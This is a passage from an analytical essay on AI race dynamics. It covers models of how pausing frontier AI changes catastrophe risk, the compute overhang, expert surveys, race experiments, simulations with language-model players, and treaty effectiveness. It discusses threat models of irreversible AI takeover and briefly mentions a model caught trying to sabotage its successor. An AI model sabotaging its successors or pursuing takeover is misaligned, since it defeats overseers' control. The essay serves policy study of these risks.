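The models also assume that the competitors agree about the danger, but governments may disagree about it even more than experts do. In the even race above, a state that puts the risk of racing at 15 percent will keep a mutual pause if *C* is at least 1.6. The minimum rises to 2.9 at 5 percent and 3.8 at 1 percent, even though the model also gives the less risky racer a smaller boost in speed. The pause holds only if the more sceptical government keeps it, so persuading the worried one further doesn't help. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists which rules would steer developers toward safety as an open question, and proposes experiments and simulations to help answer it.

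Whether states can observe each other's work is partly a technical question about chips and data centres. But even with good access, they might misjudge who is ahead, since AI systems are harder to count than missiles and tests of their abilities are imprecise. Such errors could help or hurt, because in the uneven race with *C* at 3, both states would pause if each believed it was ahead and race if each believed it was behind.

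## Estimates of how much safety a slowdown would buy

Most race models assume that a developer who slows down becomes safer. That is true only if researchers use the extra time to learn how to make later systems less dangerous, and if this knowledge grows faster than the danger from systems already running. The economist Li Gan quantifies both effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models competing AI labs during the period when AI takes over AI research.

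### When delay helps and when it hurts

Gan's "takeoff period" begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The hazard *λ*, the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet, is

*λ* = [*h(F)* + *k(F)* × speed] × e^(−*S*)

where speed means how fast *F* is rising. The term *h* is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and it accumulates every month even if nobody trains anything better. The term *k* is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accumulates with each step in capability, however long the step takes. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which shrinks both dangers. In the baseline, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later level to e^(−1.03),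 or 36 percent of what it would have been.

Slowing down gives researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with each dangerous system. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and neither racing labs nor cooperating ones would have a reason to slow down. Delay also raises the risk when all the danger comes from having the models and is the same at every level of capability, because knowledge then grows at the same rate however slowly capability rises, while each added month increases the risk.

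The timing of a pause can matter as much as its length. To set the value of safety research, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety work continuing and the stock of chips frozen, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the same pause starts halfway up the capability scale, at about month 15, the equations give a 67 percent chance. If it starts three-quarters of the way up, at about month 17, they give 90 percent, which is worse than not pausing at all, because the world would then spend a year with a system whose risk of causing a catastrophe starts at about 18 percent a month.

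Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a slowdown should come late, because time is more valuable when smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. They also point out that a company that catches a model trying to sabotage its successor can withdraw it from use. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, and the model stays in use during a pause. So the case for a late pause depends on whether developers can switch off or contain their best system, and on whether they can trust its help with safety research.

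### Compute overhang

A lab that cuts its research effort in half doesn't take twice as long. Gan assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress. At full speed a lab spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research and finishes in 18 months. If it spends a share *x* instead, the number of months *T* follows from

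2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50%/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

For *x* = 25 percent, the square root is 1.41 and the last bracket is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 3.59 and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving research therefore adds only about four months to the original 18. With a fixed stock of compute, the same cut would have added about seven months. The delay is shorter here because the lab reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed.

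A complete pause has the same problem in a stronger form. Suppose capability research stops for the first 12 months while chips keep arriving. The lab resumes with four times as much compute and finishes in 11 more months instead of 18, so a year's pause delays the end by only about five months. In Gan's equations, this compute overhang raises the chance of catastrophe after the pause from 40 percent to about 52 percent, which removes about a third of the pause's benefit. The pause still helps because safety researchers have had time to work.

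An overhang is most dangerous when an agreement collapses. Lifland and colleagues compare unused compute to "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff once a treaty dissolves. Their group's proposal for an international deal, *AI 2040*, addresses this risk with a threat to destroy the surplus chips. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could destroy chips that the other had installed since the deal, using kill switches or by placing new data centres in third countries. A simpler treaty could limit chip production from the start. But letting chips accumulate and reserving them for customers preserves more of AI's economic value, so negotiators would have to choose between preserving that value and making the pause safe to end.

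### Comparing strategies in one model

In Gan's main scenario, three labs each spend 5 percent of their compute on safety. Half the total value at stake is a prize for commercial leadership, and each month of head start raises a lab's odds of winning it. A common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that maximises their joint expected value.

| Strategy | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
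|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down, two race | 0.06% and 35% | 20 months for the two racers | 57% |
| All race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Adding the 25 percent safety requirement to the unlimited common rule lowers the last figure to 4.1 percent.

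A research share of 0.06 percent would at first be close to a ban. But compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share would be larger than all the compute the lab had at the start. The common rule therefore slows research most at the beginning and lets it speed up as safety knowledge builds.

A racing lab counts only a third of the danger it adds and is more likely to win the prize if it arrives early, so it accepts another month of delay only if that reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the labs would slow down to a 55-month takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent, even though each lab still ignored most of the danger. If they counted all the danger from their own research but still competed for the prize,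 the chance would be 33 percent. Competition and indifference to others each make the other more harmful, so a policy that weakened either would achieve much of what a common rule would.

One lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve across all three labs. That is a little less than the lab's share of the industry, so in this scenario the restrained lab mostly removes its own contribution and persuades nobody. Its rivals slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent, because the odds in their contest have changed, but they could speed up instead if the prize were smaller. As in the earlier race models, a mere promise to slow down together would not hold, and the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 does not include one.

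The safety requirement works less well than hoped because labs in the model respond by racing harder. They meet the requirement with compute taken from their customers, then move the customers' remaining compute to research. Real companies would probably not go that far, because they need the revenue, which the model ignores, so the figure of 53.6 percent may understate the benefit of safety quotas. Better safety techniques have the same problem to a lesser degree. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but the labs would speed up and raise it to 66 percent.

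More competitors also make the race shorter and riskier. Two racing labs take almost 28 months and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five take under 15 months and run an 81 percent risk. Merging two of the three leading labs would help about as much as the safety quota, but it would also concentrate control of the technology.

In Gan's model, labs would all slow to the pace of the common rule, without anyone ordering them to, if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would know that its research was making both its own and its rivals' systems more dangerous. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out misuse of published findings, because Gan treats the danger as misaligned AI.

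### Where the numbers come from

These probabilities describe an illustrative scenario, and the most important ones come from a single passage by Lifland and colleagues. Their August 2026 post proposes ways for the United States to regulate its own frontier AI companies. In their ideal version, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap that risk.

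To illustrate such a cap, Lifland and colleagues imagine assessors concluding that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the risk could fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. They give these numbers "for the sake of example" and don't show a calculation for the fall. With three companies, they say, the cap would be about 1 percent per company per month, which is a 40 percent total risk spread evenly across the companies and the 18 months. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the same total would allow each company only about 0.6 percent a month.

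The 40 percent figure is also a guess about what one country could do alone. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but they think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and algorithms. Domestic rules can therefore gain about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. If their other judgements are right, worldwide regulation should do better than 40 percent.

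Gan then applies the 40 percent to a year-long pause with frozen chips, which Lifland and colleagues did not describe, and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be. The fall from 75 to about 6 percent under a common rule is therefore not independent evidence that slowing down works, because it comes from extending one guess about a year's safety research to more than five years.

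That extension is optimistic. At the baseline rate, the 51 extra months under the common rule would make a system of a given capability about 80 times safer than it would be at the end of a race. For that to happen, safety researchers would have to keep learning at a constant rate for years while studying AI systems that barely improve, and what they learned would have to apply to much stronger ones. If their progress slowed after they solved the easier problems, a long delay would help less. The model also excludes danger after takeoff ends, on the assumption that a top system still under control could help keep its successors safe.

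If the starting risk is lower, a common rule still removes most of the danger but fewer percentage points of risk. In Gan's model, when racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 points when racing carries a 75 percent chance. Gan takes the 25 percent from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who gave it in 2022 as the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and considers it cautious for a world in which a full-speed takeoff is already happening. Below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce a race in which labs spend half their compute on research, because labs with so little to fear would spend more. It is therefore least useful at the risk levels AI researchers typically report, since surveys have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

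The length of takeoff affects the result less. Doubling the full-speed period to 36 months stretches the period under the common rule to 84 months and leaves a 4 percent risk. But *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* questions the premise behind all these scenarios, that automated research will speed up AI sharply. It accepts the evidence that AI research is heading for full automation, but finds it less clear how much this would accelerate progress or add severe risks.

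An older set of guesses divides the credit between strategies differently. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, imagined several futures with different amounts of political will:

| Future | Time for safety work | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Strong international cooperation | 10 years | 7% |
| US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| Leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 20% |
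| Small team inside a company, with little support | almost none | 45% |
| Almost no safety effort by anyone | none | 75% |

In Greenblatt's estimates, most of the reduction in risk comes from having a company that takes the danger seriously and has a few months to spare. International cooperation removes only another 6 percentage points beyond what the American government could achieve alone. In Gan's model, even a coordinated delay of a year leaves a 47 percent risk. The results differ mainly because Greenblatt assumes that companies can become more careful, while Gan's model lets labs change only their speed. A government that believed Greenblatt would worry first about whether its leading company was far enough ahead to have time to spare, and how the company would use that time.

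### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the medical benefits that delay would postpone by comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths.

His simplest calculation covers only people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would lower their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everybody, a launch raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or *x* is below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumed rejuvenation. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

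Bostrom also asks how long it would be worth waiting for AI to become safer. A life expectancy of 40 years means roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any given year. If the risk from launching is 10 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about 2.2 percentage points. An early launch makes sense when safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, and most are shorter than ten years. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year makes the waits longer, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

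A crude combination of Bostrom's model with Gan's favours a common rule, although Bostrom's title and abstract read like a case for speed. If a race carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a person has a 25 percent chance of surviving. Under the common rule, the person has a 90 percent chance of living through the 51-month delay, at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, and then a 94 percent chance of surviving, which gives a combined chance of 85 percent. If the race carries a 25 percent risk, the delay is about 30 months and the rule raises the chance of survival from 75 to 90 percent. But if racing carried only a 5 percent risk, two years of ordinary deaths at Bostrom's rate would cancel the entire gain from a perfect rule. That rate overstates the deaths during a short delay, because 170,000 deaths a day is less than 1 percent of humanity a year.

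People who also care about future generations can accept much longer delays. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of deploying AGI with the yearly chance that something else destroys civilisation. In this model, humanity should wait until another year of safety work improves the odds by no more than that yearly chance. If the background danger is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year improves the odds by more than 0.1 percentage points, a gain far too small to justify delay in Bostrom's model. The rule for when to stop is nearly the same in both models, but their conclusions differ because Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals and Binder counts the end of the species.

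Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole would. Spreading safety techniques could therefore sometimes increase the danger, because such people would become willing to deploy sooner. Bostrom leaves the interests of future people to later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström responds to Bostrom's preference for speed by calling it abhorrent to accelerate AI in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he turns 65.

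The economist Charles Jones (2024), in a model that Bostrom summarises, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. If extra income quickly stops making people much better off, faster growth justifies little risk, but the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI can also lengthen lives. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a society that learns over time whether a new technology is harmful. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If more productive technologies can also do more damage, the best policy can be to adopt them more slowly.

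Slowing AI could also prolong other dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines the idea of a "time of perils", in which civilisation can destroy itself and must either become stable or perish. Aschenbrenner had argued earlier that faster growth could shorten this phase and improve long-run survival even if it raised the risk in the near term, and the newsletter article *AI acceleration* uses their work to suggest that faster may be safer. The argument is strongest for dangers that build up every year and that AI could help remove, such as war or engineered diseases. It is weaker for the danger of building AI itself, because people face each new step in capability whether they rush or not, and if they rush they know less when they reach it.

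Power could become more concentrated with or without a slowdown. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes how a lab one year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. But the first lab whose AI begins to improve itself could move many effective years ahead. Slower progress would keep rivals closer together. However, somebody has to enforce a slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a malicious government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, while a fixed limit on research compute would apply to every company equally and make corruption easier to detect. Their preferred rule is the easiest to abuse, which is a reason to choose a cruder one in countries with weak courts.

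Given these drawbacks, some writers propose preparing the means to slow AI development without using them yet. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes" and considers the case for it strong, but says the hard questions are about what restraint would look like in practice. Preparation has much smaller drawbacks than a pause, and it matters most for governments that wait for clear evidence of danger.

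### What experts want and how well they forecast

Many of the inputs are judgements, so experts' opinions and track records matter. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society what labs should do, and 51 replied (*New Survey*). Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues chose the experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. Respondents rated 50 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and on average 85 percent agreed with each statement.

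The statement that labs "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" ranked sixteenth by average agreement. Support was weaker for limits that would apply before anybody found a danger. The statement that labs should only gradually increase the compute for their largest training runs ranked forty-first. The statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones ranked forty-ninth and drew the most disagreement, though only 16 percent disagreed. The survey covered good practice, not laws or treaties, and respondents who agreed on a pause could have had very different ideas of what was "sufficiently dangerous".

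In a much larger survey in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which made the question closer to one about a common rule and removed the fear of falling behind. About 35 percent preferred a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

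Both surveys predate the AI systems that now worry people most. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This suggests that opinion inside the companies has shifted, but the signatures don't show how many employees disagree. The signatories also asked only for the ability to slow research down, not for a slowdown itself.

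Experts have also been poor at predicting how fast AI would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked 18 months of forecasts against events. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitics, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that it would have been reasonable to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18. Todd's own 2025 projections were also too slow.

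Forecasters did better on other scorecards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the best score on a set of difficult mathematics problems was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7. For simple computer tasks the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6, and on a cybersecurity test forecasters were 20 points too low. While most forecasters underestimated progress, the AI Futures Project, which produced the 75 percent catastrophe estimate, overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their group's *AI 2027* scenario, and later data raised this to about 75 percent. This is a reason to doubt the group's 18-month takeoff more than the general view that progress is rapid.

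Researchers can check a benchmark forecast against the actual score within a year or two, but they can't build a track record for forecasts of catastrophe, such as an estimate that takeover is 75 percent likely. Skill at predicting test results doesn't show skill at predicting whether a safety technique will hold, and estimates of a slowdown's value depend mostly on that second kind of judgement.

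Errors in predicting how fast AI will progress still affect when a rule should start. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were confident that governments should slow development aggressively once AI could fully automate coding, but their median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. If most experts keep underestimating progress, a government that waits for them to agree could begin its slowdown late in the takeoff. In Gan's model, a pause that late does the least good and can even add to the danger.

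## Experiments and simulated races

The race models and the estimates of how much delay helps depend on assumptions about how competitors treat one another. Experimenters can check some of these assumptions by paying people to race, or to share the cost of avoiding a loss. Other researchers have put people or language models in the roles of governments and AI companies to see what they do.

### A race for a £2 prize

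*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the closest test of the race models, an online experiment run in several sessions between June 2024 and July 2025. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The experiment's game resembles the evolutionary race models, which Han had also worked on.

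Participants raced in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's position and previous choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so an average race took nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Each round also paid both players 1 point if both chose Safe, or 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6.

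Only the winner of the race could lose everything to a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 58 percent of the time. The share was 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they did not. The 10 percent group was added later, and 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of those in the 60 percent group, so its higher share of Unsafe play is weak evidence that people respond to risk.

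The payoffs help explain why a maximum setback risk of 90 percent didn't deter people. In a nine-round race, two players who always play Safe expect 59 points each, and two who always play Unsafe expect 7 each. But a player who plays Unsafe just once against a rival who always plays Safe wins by half a step with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and expects 99 points.

The best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that the participant would play it too were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. In a second analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

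The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Participants who were behind played Unsafe more often only when both players had just played Safe, and this result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After playing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again than those who were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their planned hypotheses had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before governments base a policy on the fear of falling behind.

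Before the race, each participant also chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice didn't predict who would play Unsafe. If executives behave similarly, appointing cautious ones would do less for safety than restraining their rivals.

The experiment supports one part of the case for a common rule, that developers take more care when they see their rivals taking care. It doesn't test such a rule, because every pair raced without a regulator. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown in later versions. People who stand to lose about £2 have little reason to be careful, so the 58 percent figure is almost no guide to how often a company would cut corners. The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to hold for companies, because researchers have found it in many other repeated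 games.

### Sharing the cost of avoiding a disaster

A setback in that race hurt only the winner, but an AI catastrophe would also hurt those who had been careful. Economists study this kind of problem with public-goods experiments, in which everyone benefits from what each person contributes. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe one by Barrett and Dannenberg in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. It tested what happens when nobody knows exactly where disaster begins.

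Barrett and Dannenberg put people in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost €15. The players could make proposals and pledges first, but these weren't binding. Ten groups played each version:

| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups that avoided it |
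|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Unknown, between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Unknown, between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Unknown, between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Unknown, between 100 and 200 | 0% |

The sudden collapse follows from the payoffs. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and is about to reach that number, holding one back also costs the player €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by about 1 percentage point, an expected loss of only €0.15, so it pays to let others contribute. If the threshold is between 140 and 160, the expected loss is about €0.75, still less than the gain from holding back. If it is between 145 and 155, the expected loss is about €1.50, so contributing pays.

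AI developers are like the groups that failed, because nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can pace themselves along a safety threshold, leaves out this uncertainty. However, the same arithmetic suggests that uncertainty discourages cooperation less when the disaster is worse. If each player stood to lose €150, contributing would pay even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that consider a catastrophe far worse than restraint might therefore cooperate without knowing where the danger starts.

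Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning partway through a game could restore cooperation. They divided 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia into groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 toward a group target in each of ten rounds. If a group missed its target, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed.

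At a target of $120, 90 percent of the groups that knew the target would have succeeded, compared with 30 percent of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 raised the success rate only to 40 percent, while one that narrowed the range to $108–$132 raised it to 70 percent. With ten groups in each version, the rise from 30 to 70 percent could be chance, but the precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received it gave the $132 ($22 a player) that would have guaranteed safety. If AI is similar, a vague warning sign will change little, and a precise one may bring governments close to safety but still leave them short of it.

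Hurlstone and colleagues review earlier experiments that tested ways to help groups coordinate. Tavoni and colleagues forced three of six players to contribute nothing for three rounds while the others contributed the maximum. The three kept contributing less afterward, but when everyone could announce non-binding pledges, those players made up much of the difference and groups avoided disaster far more often. Milinski and colleagues added an intermediate target halfway through, which helped modestly. Players knew the threshold in both experiments. When the threshold was uncertain, groups typically pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged.

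Penalties might close that gap. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let students choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group whose members could not. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end more than 90 percent had joined it, and nearly all of them contributed fully, while contributions in the other group collapsed. The students saw the alternative fail repeatedly, with little to lose, before they accepted sanctions, but governments would have to accept them before the first catastrophe.

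Sanctions can also fail. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a similar game played by 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished generous contributors as much as free-riders, which cancelled the benefit of sanctions. A treaty that lets each country punish whomever it likes might have the same problem, so an agreed procedure for deciding who has broken the rules would be safer.

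Most of the people in these experiments were students who decided alone and answered to nobody, whereas governments have advisers, voters and years to negotiate. This difference probably matters less for the threshold results, since experts would calculate the incentive to hold back at least as quickly as students. It matters more for sanctions, because a student can fine another student for a few coins, while a government that punishes a nuclear power risks retaliation.

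### Playing out a crisis

Role-playing exercises give people more realistic choices, but researchers have less control over the conditions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Sessions usually had 8 to 12 players, split into teams representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions of its own invention and decided how to use its research effort. Teams could keep their moves secret, and a facilitator decided the results.

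Companies usually raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Cutting off chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

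Cooperation usually required governments to step in, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even when teams agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust one another and often deceived each other. The facilitators came to believe that a successful agreement must guarantee each side's independence, whatever its political system. In the moratorium model, such a guarantee would shrink the winner's advantage and make a pause easier to keep.

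At least 39 of the sessions included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance, so the players knew more about the subject than ordinary students would. But the game was built around a race, so it isn't surprising that players raced. The facilitators also decided how safe each advanced AI turned out to be, so their conclusion that good outcomes "almost always require coordination" partly reflects their own judgement. They had designed the game, had filled in record forms for only 17 sessions, and didn't count how often each pattern occurred. The players' deception is more informative, because no rule required them to break their agreements.

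### A simulated regulator

Language models can play such games far more often than people can. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, their investors and customers, a testing organisation, the news media and a regulator over 40 months. Language models made the decisions of the companies, investors and regulator in some runs, while fixed rules determined them in others.

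Each month the simulated regulator saw test scores, market shares, accidents and headlines, and chose whether to intervene. Its main options had these effects:

| Intervention | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Ask for a voluntary commitment | Boosts safety publicity for a while |
| Publish an advisory | Makes business and cautious customers trust test rankings 10% less |
| Require safety disclosures | Boosts safety publicity and makes research 5% less efficient |
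| Order an audit | Makes research 15% less efficient for three months |
| Impose a sanction | Makes research less efficient, cuts investors' funding by 10% and lowers the chance of an accident by a quarter while it lasts |

The programmers chose these numbers, so the table lists assumptions, not evidence about real audits or sanctions. An audit in the simulation cannot block a model's release and does not directly make accidents less likely. In one run, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share within a month of a critical accident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, and the company eventually recovered to about 68 percent of the market.

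Dave and colleagues also ran the simulation without the regulator, but drew no conclusion because the effect on market concentration was small or changed direction between runs. The simulation could hardly have shown deterrence, because nobody told the language models playing companies about the regulator's actions. They could notice that their research had slowed, but they couldn't change course to avoid a penalty they didn't know about. In the runs with fixed rules, companies did move money from research to safety after an intervention, but only because the programmers had written that response into the rules.

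The paper's main result is about secret test questions, which evaluators use to stop companies from training their models to pass. In the runs with language models, making the tests private brought scores closer to what users experienced on 10 of 13 tests, but moved them further away on the other three. Regulators that tie a model's release to its test scores therefore can't assume that secrecy makes every test more accurate.

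The simulated companies' behavior also depended on which language model ran them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned accidents in about 62 percent of its planning decisions, its Claude Opus 4.6 in 33 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 21 percent. Companies run by Opus also spent a smaller share of their budgets on safety. When Dave and colleagues repeated a scenario in which they announced a rival's breakthrough, companies sometimes raised their research spending and sometimes cut it. Other researchers have found that language models drift toward an average personality and vary less than people do. This is a serious weakness when models stand in for heads of government, because one unusual leader's decision can cause a treaty to fail.

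These simulations are better at finding possible side effects of a rule than at predicting whether companies or states would obey it. Dave and colleagues have proposed a more relevant test, in which a company promises a certain level of safety spending and the regulator checks later and penalises any shortfall. They have not run it yet, and experimenters would still need to test whether people respond to the penalty in the same way.

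## Statistical studies of whether international treaties work

Governments have made more than 250,000 international treaties, so researchers can study how states behave after they accept a common rule. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### A review of 224 studies

The broadest study is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues at the Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years. His team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. His co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines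 the results of many studies. The team analysed 53 treaties.

The studies measured outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, so the team had to convert their results to a single scale. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) proposed dividing each effect by the normal variation in the outcome, which shows how big the change was. The team later used Z-statistics instead, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A treaty that cuts pollution by 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.25 points, gets a Z of 4, while one that cuts it by 10 percent, with a standard error of 10 points, gets only 1. A high Z can therefore reflect a precise estimate as well as a large effect, so the scale may favour fields with plentiful data, such as trade.

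Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that two of the largest intended effects in studies of social outcomes also came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which reduced child labour and made migration easier.

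The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review, which linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they ignore them. But the results depend partly on the method. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* describes earlier work by Simmons, who found a weak improvement in measles vaccination after countries ratified the convention, and no significant change in uptake of another vaccine.

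An AI treaty would have most in common with security treaties, and the evidence on those is thin. The review covers 53 treaties in six policy areas, an average of about nine per area, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade may not have been studied rigorously. The review also includes only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out most of the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its failure to find that security treaties work is therefore much weaker evidence against them than a finding that they don't work would be.

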